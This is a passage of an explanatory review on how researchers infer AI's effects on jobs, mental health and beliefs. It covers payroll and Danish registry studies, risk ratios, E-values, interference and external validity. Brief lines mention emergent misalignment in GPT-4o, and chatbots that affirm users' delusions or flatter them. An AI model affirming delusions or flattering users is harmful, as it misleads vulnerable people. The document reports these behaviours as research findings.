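When researchers cannot randomize exposure to AI, they have to compare people or occupations whose exposure differs for other reasons. The best observational data are on jobs, because payroll and tax records cover millions of workers month by month. Data on mental health are much more limited, and for beliefs it is often unclear what researchers should measure.

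### Young workers in exposed occupations

The claim about jobs is that AI reduces the employment of young people in occupations whose work it can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, a US payroll company. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into quintiles by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

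Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile still grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculates that the decline among young exposed workers could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

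Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's causal effect. They compare occupations, and occupations that differ in exposure to AI also differ in pay, education and many other ways.

### How researchers score exposure

Exposure in this study is a property of an occupation. It does not record whether any particular worker or firm uses AI. The main score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who broke occupations down into the tasks listed in a US government database. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It counts as partly exposed if this would require additional software built around the model. In the version that the payroll study uses, GPT-4 made the ratings, and partly exposed tasks count half:

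exposure = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × partly exposed tasks) / all tasks

An occupation with ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed and four partly exposed, scores (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6.

The score measures what AI could speed up, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. Employers could therefore hire more people even where the score is high, for instance if cheaper legal advice leads more clients to ask for it.

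Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of requests to Claude, which separate requests to do a whole task from requests for help with one. In occupations one standard deviation higher on whole-task requests, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 50. Requests for help had no clear relationship with young people's employment. AI replacing young workers would explain this pattern better than a general decline in office work would, although Claude's users are only some of the people who use AI.

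### What fixed effects remove

One rival explanation is that young people in exposed occupations happened to work for firms that were in trouble anyway. In an invented example, a software company employs 80 young people in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs, while a supermarket chain employs 20 in exposed jobs and 80 in other jobs. The software company loses business and cuts every type of job by 20%, and the supermarket chain cuts none. Across the two firms, employment falls from 100 to 84 in exposed jobs and from 100 to 96 in other jobs, although neither firm treated exposed workers differently.

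Fixed effects remove this kind of difference. For each age group, the payroll study fits a model of the following form:

log(expected employment) = a(firm, quintile) + b(firm, month) + g(quintile, month)

The first term absorbs lasting differences, such as a software company always employing more programmers. The second absorbs anything that changes a firm's employment in a given month by the same proportion in every quintile, such as a fall in sales or a rise in borrowing costs. The third, the one of interest, shows whether exposed jobs declined relative to other jobs within the same firm. It would be zero in the invented example.

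The model cannot control for a shock that affects exposed jobs more than other jobs in the same firm. If a bank responds to high interest rates by hiring fewer junior analysts but as many cashiers as before, the model's estimate of the effect of exposure will include that difference.

The 19% figure does not use firm fixed effects, and the result is less secure with these controls. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (February 2026) reported a decline of about 16% by October 2025 that became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. In the August revision, with improved data processing, the estimates still pointed to a decline, but their precision varied between samples.

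### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the rate increases explain most of the fall in young workers' employment. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence on timing deserves attention. Advertised vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT designed for companies.

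They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would seem to hit only the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups also lose members to ageing, but younger colleagues replace them. The lack of a gap among older workers is therefore weaker evidence of an AI effect than it seems. However, ageing does not explain why the gap between exposed and other occupations opened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the rate at which workers aged out of the group had not changed meaningfully.

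The evidence on interest rates depends on the outcome measured. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026) used monthly US unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022 and stabilized after ChatGPT's launch. A model without interest rates gives a large effect of exposure after the launch, but that effect is no longer significant once the model allows interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

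This result challenges the payroll study less than it seems to, because people generally claim unemployment insurance after losing a job, while the payroll gap comes from young people who were never hired. Because unemployment insurance records miss many recent graduates, Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gaps opened before ChatGPT was released. This is stronger evidence against AI as the original cause, but these job records end in December 2024 and don't cover the widening since then.

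By contrast, Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government employment records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries and states, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Tucker estimates that interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring also fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to attribute to AI because few firms could have reorganized their work within weeks.

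Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll result. The most exposed quintile grew 17.8 percentage points less than the least exposed, compared with 17.9 without the control. But the sensitivity scores come from pre-2020 data and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, which is better evidence that rates don't explain it.

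Earlier over-hiring can explain part of the decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with its level in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic rise, and were complete by the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Over-hiring is therefore a good explanation for the decline before ChatGPT but not for the decline after it, unless the level in 2018 and 2019 was already unusually high.

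Education is the most serious remaining alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is not statistically significant. Pandemic disruption may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, which would reduce hiring in graduate occupations whether or not they use AI. But if language models are best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, education may be part of how AI has its effect, and controlling for it would remove some of what the researchers want to measure. The data cannot show which interpretation is right, but exposed occupations with few graduates also declined, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

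The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) but different gaps in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights respondents may explain some of the difference.

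### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had information that the payroll study lacks, on who had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed for adopters and for non-adopters:

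effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT launched. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves a change close to zero, and the study rules out average effects on earnings larger than 2% two years after the launch. Even workers who used chatbots daily, or who thought they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more as a result.

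Early-career employment fell in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point on the early-career share of employment at these workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so adoption could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of an overall decline of about 0.6 points.

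This upper limit assumes that workplaces without encouragement were unaffected. But about 41% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers took no initiative, compared with 76% where employers encouraged it but did nothing more. The same problem arises in a trial when the control group uses AI anyway. If the effect depends on workers' use, comparing groups whose use differs by 35 points would capture only about a third of it. Moving from no use to universal use could then lower the early-career share by nearly 1 point and go undetected in the study. That is an extreme case, since the central estimate is near zero, but the Danish result does not exclude a sizable effect.

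The design also cannot detect an effect that is the same at both kinds of workplace. If all employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, the subtraction would remove the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". They argue that it is small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. This is reassuring about workers in general but is weak evidence about those at the start of their careers. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that is evidence against this kind of anticipation. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

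The two main studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest.

| | US payroll study | Danish registry study |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Tasks in an occupation that AI could speed up | Actual chatbot use, or encouragement by an employer |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters within the same occupation |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
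| Main result | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25 | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% |
| Strongest rival explanation | A separate shock to graduate occupations | AI affects adopters and non-adopters alike |

The Danish records end in the year when the US decline first became significant within firms, so they would miss any effect that appeared in 2025 or 2026. On present evidence, AI has probably not caused widespread job losses. It may well have reduced entry-level hiring in the United States, but nobody has established how much of the 19% is due to AI.

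### From case reports to rates of illness

The claim about mental health is that chatbots make some people ill or worsen an existing illness. The strongest rival explanation is that people who are already unwell, or becoming so, turn to chatbots. To compare the risks, a researcher has to fill all four cells of a table:

| | Became ill | Did not become ill |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots heavily | A | B |
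| Did not | C | D |

The risk ratio is the risk among heavy users divided by the risk among everyone else:

risk ratio = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

Case reports and press reports supply only part of cell A. One review of press coverage included 71 news articles that described just 36 cases, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Journalists also choose which cases to report, and a death or a lawsuit is more newsworthy than months of chatbot use without harm. This selection makes the published cases unrepresentative both of users and of people who become ill.

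The missing denominator is cell B, along with the whole second row. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given month, and chatbots have no effect on this. 100 million users would still have 10,000 first episodes every month, and many of these people would have discussed their delusions with a chatbot. A few hundred reported cases therefore cannot show that chatbots raise the risk, and because nobody knows what fraction of cases is reported, they cannot show that the risk is small either. Case reports can still suggest which users to study.

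Companies can count their users, so they can estimate what share of them show signs of a mental health problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week, or 7 in every 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure does not measure how many of them would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT. Parikh and colleagues compare research that relies on such platform data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. Small detection errors also matter when a condition is rare. If the detection method wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 healthy users, about 5 of the 7 people flagged in every 10,000 would be false alarms.

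A search of patient records at a US medical center found about 1.3 cases of AI psychosis per 10,000 patients, including patients who do not use chatbots. The risk among users remains unknown because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the records cannot show how many of the other patients were heavy users. Doctors may also be more likely to ask about chatbots when a patient's delusions involve AI, which would make the association between chatbot use and psychosis look stronger than it is.

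Surveys can count people with and without symptoms among both AI users and non-users, as the survey of young Americans did, but a one-time survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the AI use came first. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

### A cohort study of adolescents

A cohort study can help show whether a suspected cause came before an illness, because it starts with people who do not have the illness and follows them over time. Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study on chatbots and depression as an example of how researchers could design one. It has no participants or results yet.

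The study would enroll adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never had a diagnosis of depression. For 12 months, researchers would measure chatbot use through questionnaires and phone logs, since people misjudge their own screen time. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would also record mental health at the start, family circumstances, social media use and relationships with friends.

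Enrolling only adolescents who have no diagnosis reduces reverse causation but does not eliminate it. Someone may feel low in January, start talking to a chatbot in February and receive a diagnosis in April. Mood also changes during the study and can be both a cause and a result of chatbot use, so simply adjusting for mood in March would remove part of the effect of use in February.

Parikh and colleagues recommend methods for exposures that change over time, including marginal structural models. These models give more weight to participants whose chatbot use was unexpected given their history. For example, if an adolescent had a 20% chance of heavy use based on earlier mood and other records, and did become a heavy user, they would count five times. After this weighting, recorded mood no longer predicts who uses chatbots heavily. The method works only if the researchers have recorded the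 relevant factors. If a family breakup that nobody asked about affects both chatbot use and mental health, the weighting doesn't remove that confounding.

Companies are also likely to update the chatbot's model during the 12 months. And chatbot use may cause harm by replacing other things, such as sleep or time with friends. That harm would still be an effect of the chatbot, but it would need a different remedy from harm caused by the conversations themselves.

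Depression is common enough among adolescents for such a study to be practical. If 8% of light users and 10% of heavy users developed it within a year, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than for a trial of rare psychotic episodes. The adolescents would choose their own level of use, which avoids the ethical problem of a trial, but confounding would be the main reason to doubt the result.

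### Beliefs

The claim about beliefs is that the spread of AI changes what a population thinks. Before collecting data, researchers have to decide which changes would count. People could become less accurate about facts, more confident, more alike in their opinions or more divided, and some of these can happen without the others. If chatbots moved half their users toward a policy and the other half away from it by the same amount, average support would stay the same even though millions of people had changed their minds.

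Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can check answers against known facts. But a test of facts may miss what matters about a belief, such as whether someone acts on it. There is no correct political opinion, so a change in opinion is not in itself a harm. To call it harmful, researchers must also judge how the change came about, for instance through false claims.

Surveys provide good population data on how many people use AI for health. Parikh and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults in which 17% used AI for health purposes, including symptom checkers and fitness apps. In a separate poll, about one in six adults asked chatbots for health information at least monthly. These figures show how many people AI could influence, but not whether anyone's beliefs about health became more or less accurate. The ratings of 1.5 million Claude conversations are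 closer to evidence of changed beliefs, but they measure a conversation's potential to distort beliefs, not what the user believed afterwards.

A simple comparison of users and non-users would be badly confounded. In the same 2025 survey, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education also affects what people know, so AI users would probably do better on a test of facts even if AI had taught them nothing. Comparing the population before and after the spread of chatbots avoids this problem, but elections, wars and social media also change opinions over the same years.

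The expected effects may also be too small for ordinary polls to detect. The UK persuasion trial implies that a single conversation could still shift opinion by about 4 points on a 100-point scale a month later. If 10% of a population had such a conversation, and all the chatbots argued for the same side, average opinion would move by 0.4 points. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, two polls would need about 88,000 respondents each to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. A typical poll has one or two thousand. A lack of change in polls is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have no effect.

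No population study has yet shown that AI has changed a society's beliefs. The claim that it has currently rests on persuasion trials and on evidence that many people use AI. Even a very large poll could not attribute a change in beliefs to AI, because people who never use chatbots are also indirectly exposed to it.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can adjust only for confounders they have measured, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain an association completely. The E-value, proposed by the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding in 2017, is a simple measure of this.

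Suppose that the confounder is *a* times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, and that it multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. The largest risk ratio it can produce by itself is

a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the answer when both associations are equally strong. Setting *a* and *b* to E, and the whole expression to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² = RR(2E − 1). The solution is

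E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, E is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. After adjustment for the measured confounders, an unmeasured one could explain the whole association if it were at least 3.4 times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed and multiplied the risk by at least 3.4. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher.

In the earlier invented example of loneliness and chatbots, heavy users had 1.7 times the risk of delusional symptoms, which gives an E-value of 2.8. Loneliness was 2.25 times as common among heavy users (75% compared with 33%) and multiplied the risk by 5. Although 2.25 is below 2.8, the formula gives 2.25 × 5 / 6.25 = 1.8, which exceeds 1.7, so loneliness was strong enough to produce the entire association.

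| Association | Ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer, lowest estimate | 9 | 17.5 |
| Elevated psychosis risk and using chatbots several times a day | 2.22 | 3.9 |
| AI exposure and employment at ages 22 to 25 | 0.81 | 1.8 |

The smoking figure comes from *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026), which puts smokers' risk of cancer at 9 to 30 times that of non-smokers. To explain even the lowest estimate, a hidden trait would have to be 17.5 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of cancer by 17.5, and it is very hard to think of a trait that does both.

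The employment ratio is below 1, so the calculation uses its inverse, 1.23, which gives an E-value of 1.8. This is only a rough guide, because the payroll study compares growth in employment and not the risks of individuals, but it is low enough to be a concern. Education, for example, is very strongly associated with exposure, since no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. When *a* is very large, the formula comes close to *b*, so a separate shock to graduate jobs would need a ratio of only a little over 1.23 to explain the result. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, interest rates and remote work together, the interval for the gap includes zero. The E-value for the limit of that interval is 1, which means that no hidden confounder is needed for the interval to include zero.

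The psychosis survey has a higher E-value, but loneliness, sleep problems and earlier trauma could together be strong enough to explain the association. The E-value also addresses only confounding. It does not account for reverse causation, which is the more obvious worry about that survey, or for errors in measurement and participant selection.

### What Hill's other viewpoints add

An E-value quantifies Hill's first viewpoint, strength. Strong associations are harder to explain away, but a weak one may still be causal, and a small increase in risk can harm many people when the exposure is widespread. None of the associations in jobs or mental health is nearly as strong as the one for smoking, so arguments that they are causal have to rely more on Hill's other viewpoints.

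Evidence about timing has been most useful for claims about jobs. Vacancies began falling in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT cannot have started the decline. It could still have contributed later, and the relative decline within firms from 2024 fits that explanation better. Swedish researchers writing in ProMarket used a similar sequence. Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT launched, and the researchers report little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in job advertisements.

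For mental health, timing is most informative in individual cases, such as those of patients whose symptoms began before they used a chatbot. It is less informative when symptoms appear after chatbot use, because early signs of psychosis can go unnoticed for months, and a chat log may be the first written record of them.

The evidence for a dose-response relationship, which Hill called a biological gradient, is mixed. Compared with the least exposed quintile, young people's employment grew 4 points more in the second quintile, 1 point less in the third, 15 less in the fourth and 18 less in the fifth. That looks more like a step than a steady slope. The decline in the most exposed quintile was largest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, but in Denmark heavier use made no difference to earnings. Confounding can also produce a gradient, since the share of graduates tends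 to rise with exposure. The relationship between chatbot use and depression might not be steady either. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use could help people while extreme use harms them, in which case a study that tested only for a linear relationship could miss both effects.

The payroll records and Tucker's government data both show that young people's employment fell in exposed work, and this agreement is valuable because the data come from different sources. Five other ways of scoring exposure also give a decline of 10 to 13% in the most exposed quintile. But all of these comparisons cover the same country and the same years, so a shock to American graduates would affect them all. A harder test would be to repeat the payroll analysis in countries where interest rates, pandemic schooling and AI adoption followed different paths. The Danish study comes closest so far. It found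 the same decline among young workers but did not find that firms' adoption of AI was responsible.

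## Why a result at one level may fail at another

Direct evidence about whole societies is scarce, so people often argue for society-level claims from experiments on models or users. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A model shows a harmful behavior in an experiment.
2. Models in everyday use show it often enough to matter.
3. Users respond to it.
4. Their response lasts.
5. Substitution and adaptation do not cancel it.

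Each premise in an argument that AI harms society needs its own kind of evidence, and a single experiment rarely supports more than one or two of them. The table uses the claim that chatbots make delusions more common as an example.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Closest evidence for delusions |
|---|---|---|
| A model shows the behavior | A controlled experiment on the model | Aquilina and colleagues: some chatbots often affirm delusions and others rarely do |
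| Models in use show it often enough | Records of real conversations | Sharma and colleagues: fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| Users respond | A trial that measures users' beliefs | Batista and Griffiths: an ordinary chatbot made people more confident about a number rule |
| The response lasts | Follow-up over months or years | Case reports, without a comparison group |
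| Nothing cancels it | A comparison of whole populations | Diagnosis rates, without matching data on chatbot use |

A strong result for the first premise can leave the second unresolved. For example, emergent misalignment is well established in GPT-4o, but few users will encounter it unless companies fine-tune models on very bad data.

Substitution means the chatbot takes the place of something else. If a user would have found the same encouragement in an online forum, the chatbot has added no harm. Adaptation means people or institutions change their behavior in response, as when users learn to discount flattery or a company retrains its model. Either can also make the harm worse, for instance if the chatbot replaces a friend who would have questioned the delusion.

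### When one person's exposure affects another

Interference makes the fifth premise especially hard to test. The usual definition of an effect gives each person two possible outcomes, one with the exposure and one without it. If other people's exposure matters too, two are not enough. In a population of *n* people, the outcome for person *i* is then

Yᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where each *a* is 1 for someone who uses AI and 0 for someone who does not. Even 200 people can divide into users and non-users in 2²⁰⁰ ways, so researchers have to simplify. They might assume that only two things matter: whether the person uses AI (*a*) and what share of the population does (*s*). The average outcome is then Y(a, s).

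In an invented example, 200 applicants compete for 100 jobs, and AI helps people write better applications.

| Who uses AI | Users who get a job | Non-users who get a job | All applicants who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half the applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | – | 50% |

A trial that gives AI to a random half of the applicants compares users with non-users and finds a benefit of 20 points:

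Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 60% − 40% = 20 points

The effect on total employment of everyone using AI, compared with nobody using it, is zero:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 50% − 50% = 0

The randomization was fair, and the 20 points correctly measure the benefit to an applicant of using AI while half the others do. But they would mislead a government that wants to reduce unemployment, because half of the apparent benefit is harm to the control group. Compared with a world without AI, users gained 10 points and non-users lost 10. A larger trial of the same design would only estimate the 20 points more precisely.

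The total effect is exactly zero only because the number of jobs is fixed. If universal use of AI made applicants productive enough that employers created 10 extra jobs, 55% of them would get a job. The total effect would then be 5 percentage points, a quarter of what the trial found.

Interference can also hide harm. Suppose someone starts confiding in a chatbot and stops calling a friend, which makes the friend lonelier. A trial that follows only users misses the friend's loneliness. If the friend is in the control group, the trial also underestimates the harm to users, because it compares them with people the chatbot has made lonelier.

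### Job-search help in France

A trial in France found a similar pattern among real job seekers. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a program for graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. Private agencies assigned each graduate a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them weekly. The agencies earned most of their fee only if the graduate found a job lasting at least six months and stayed in work.

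The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market got the offer. In the markets with no offers, they could measure Y(0, 0), the outcome when nobody has the exposure, which is never observed in an ordinary trial.

After eight months, people offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without an offer. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no program. Those with an offer were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no program, and this difference was not statistically significant. An ordinary trial, which compares people only within the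 same areas, would have reported the 2.5-point difference as the program's benefit.

Only 35% of those offered the program enrolled, so the effect on each participant was larger. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found long-term jobs because of the program. The same areas had about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 participants, and 48 of them missed out on jobs. Comparing only people within the treated areas would have shown a gain of 57 jobs and no losses. By 12 months, even the difference within those areas had disappeared. The program seems to have helped some people find work a little sooner while others took longer.

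The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and a net effect of zero jobs is well within the margin of error. The loss appeared among men but not women, which the researchers could not explain. It also did not grow as more people in an area received offers, as it should have if those people were displacing others. The trial may have been too small to detect such a trend. Eligible graduates were on average only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of graduates with an offer from 25% to 75% added offers for less than a tenth of all young job seekers.

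Displacement should be worst where jobs are scarce, and it was. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, reports a loss of 7.7 points for untreated people in the most competitive markets. Results from other programs vary. Crépon and colleagues cite a British evaluation and an experiment in an online labor market that found little displacement, and a Danish study that found signs of a lot. Researchers should therefore measure interference in each case rather than assume that it always or never cancels a benefit.

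### What short experiments miss

Parikh and colleagues compare existing experiments on AI's effects to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Each experiment reduces AI to a simple treatment, uses it for one task and measures the outcome soon afterwards. Such an experiment may reveal a mechanism, but it cannot show how years of use affect depression or cognition, or whether people who rely on AI for health advice start to seek medical care differently.

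This is a little harsh on the four-week trials of chatbots and loneliness, but a month is still short for an effect that builds up. Suppose that each month of use adds an effect *e*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. After many months the total approaches

e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

Suppose a warmer chatbot worsens emotional health by 0.02 standard deviations a month (*e*). The trial by Kirk and colleagues could not have ruled this out, since its interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05. The long-run harm depends on the share of the effect that survives each month (*r*). If half survives, the total never exceeds 0.04, which hardly matters. If 95% survives, the total approaches 0.4, a serious harm. If nothing fades, it reaches 1.2 after five years. A one-month trial without later follow-up cannot show which of these is true. For political opinions,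 the UK persuasion trial suggests that *r* is about 0.4 after a single conversation, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for loneliness. The monthly effect *e* might also change as people get used to the chatbot or become more dependent on it.

Parikh and colleagues also argue that AI breaks the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which underlies most analyses of trials. SUTVA requires that one person's exposure does not affect another's outcome, and that the exposure is the same for everyone who has it. AI breaks the first requirement because algorithms use collective behavior to decide what people see. One person's interactions with an AI system can change their friends' news feeds, so personal exposure for one becomes ambient exposure for others. AI breaks the second requirement because a chatbot adapts to its user, so two people who talk to the same chatbot every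 day may receive very different treatments.

A trial can estimate the average effect of access to a chatbot even if the chatbot adapts, just as a trial of psychotherapy can even though therapists treat every patient differently. But that average holds only for a similar mix of users and conversations. Interference is harder to deal with because following individuals for longer does not remove it. Researchers have to randomize whole groups, as Crépon and colleagues did.

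### From code to released software

An effect can also shrink between a single task and the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It estimated how their output changed after they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

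| Stage of production | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four.

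Their explanation is that people remain a weak link. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide when to release it. In their model, the output of each stage combines with human effort at the next, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI's output *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight, a single stage produces

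output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. No further increase in code could raise output beyond that.

This study is observational, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and found no difference in trends before adoption. But developers may adopt a new tool when they start an ambitious project, which would bring many commits at first and few releases. This could explain part of the gap, but not why use of new apps has not grown, although people may need more time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

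Despite these doubts, the gap is a good reason not to treat a gain on a task as a gain in an industry's output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 26% increase in completed tasks among 4,867 developers in randomized trials, but releases may have risen by less.

The same reasoning applies to harms. If AI lets a fraudster write ten times as many messages, the number of victims may not rise tenfold, because the fraudster also needs ways to receive the money and avoid the police. But bottlenecks can disappear. If AI takes over reviewing code or moving stolen money, output at the last stage could rise quickly, so the 30% figure describes only current tools.

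### What it takes to carry a result over

Cartwright and Deaton, in *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials*, argue that basing a policy on a trial requires an argument linking the two. If that argument is only a vague claim that the settings are similar, the trial's rigor does not support the policy. They recommend preparing the argument when designing the trial, by working out why the treatment has an effect and testing the factors likely to differ elsewhere.

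Many of these are support factors, meaning other conditions that a cause needs to have its effect. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic can't improve the children's health where there is no working clinic. Suppose a chatbot strengthens delusions by 30 points on a 100-point scale, but only in people who are already vulnerable and sleeping badly. If they make up 2% of a trial, the average effect is 0.6 points, which the researchers will probably not detect. If they make up 20% of a clinic's patients, the average there is 6 points. Both averages are correct, but each applies only to groups with the same share of such people.

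The effect of a cause can also depend on what other causes of the outcome are present. Shimonovich and colleagues give an invented example about alcohol and tuberculosis in two populations. Among people in overcrowded housing, 90% of drinkers in both populations develop the disease. Among non-drinkers, 70% do in the first population and 40% in the second. Drinking therefore adds 20 percentage points in the first and 50 in the second. They suggest that when results differ between places, researchers should ask whether differences in other causes explain this, instead of simply counting how often a result repeats.

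Repetition can mislead when nobody knows why a result occurs. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because the farmer has fed it every day, until one morning the farmer wrings its neck. More feedings would not have helped the chicken predict this, and repeating a chatbot trial under the same conditions may not help researchers predict when the result will fail to hold.

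Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list threats to generalizing but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, because naming a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. They therefore set out "licenses to transport", conditions under which a result from one population holds in another.

In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

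effect in New York = Σ (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

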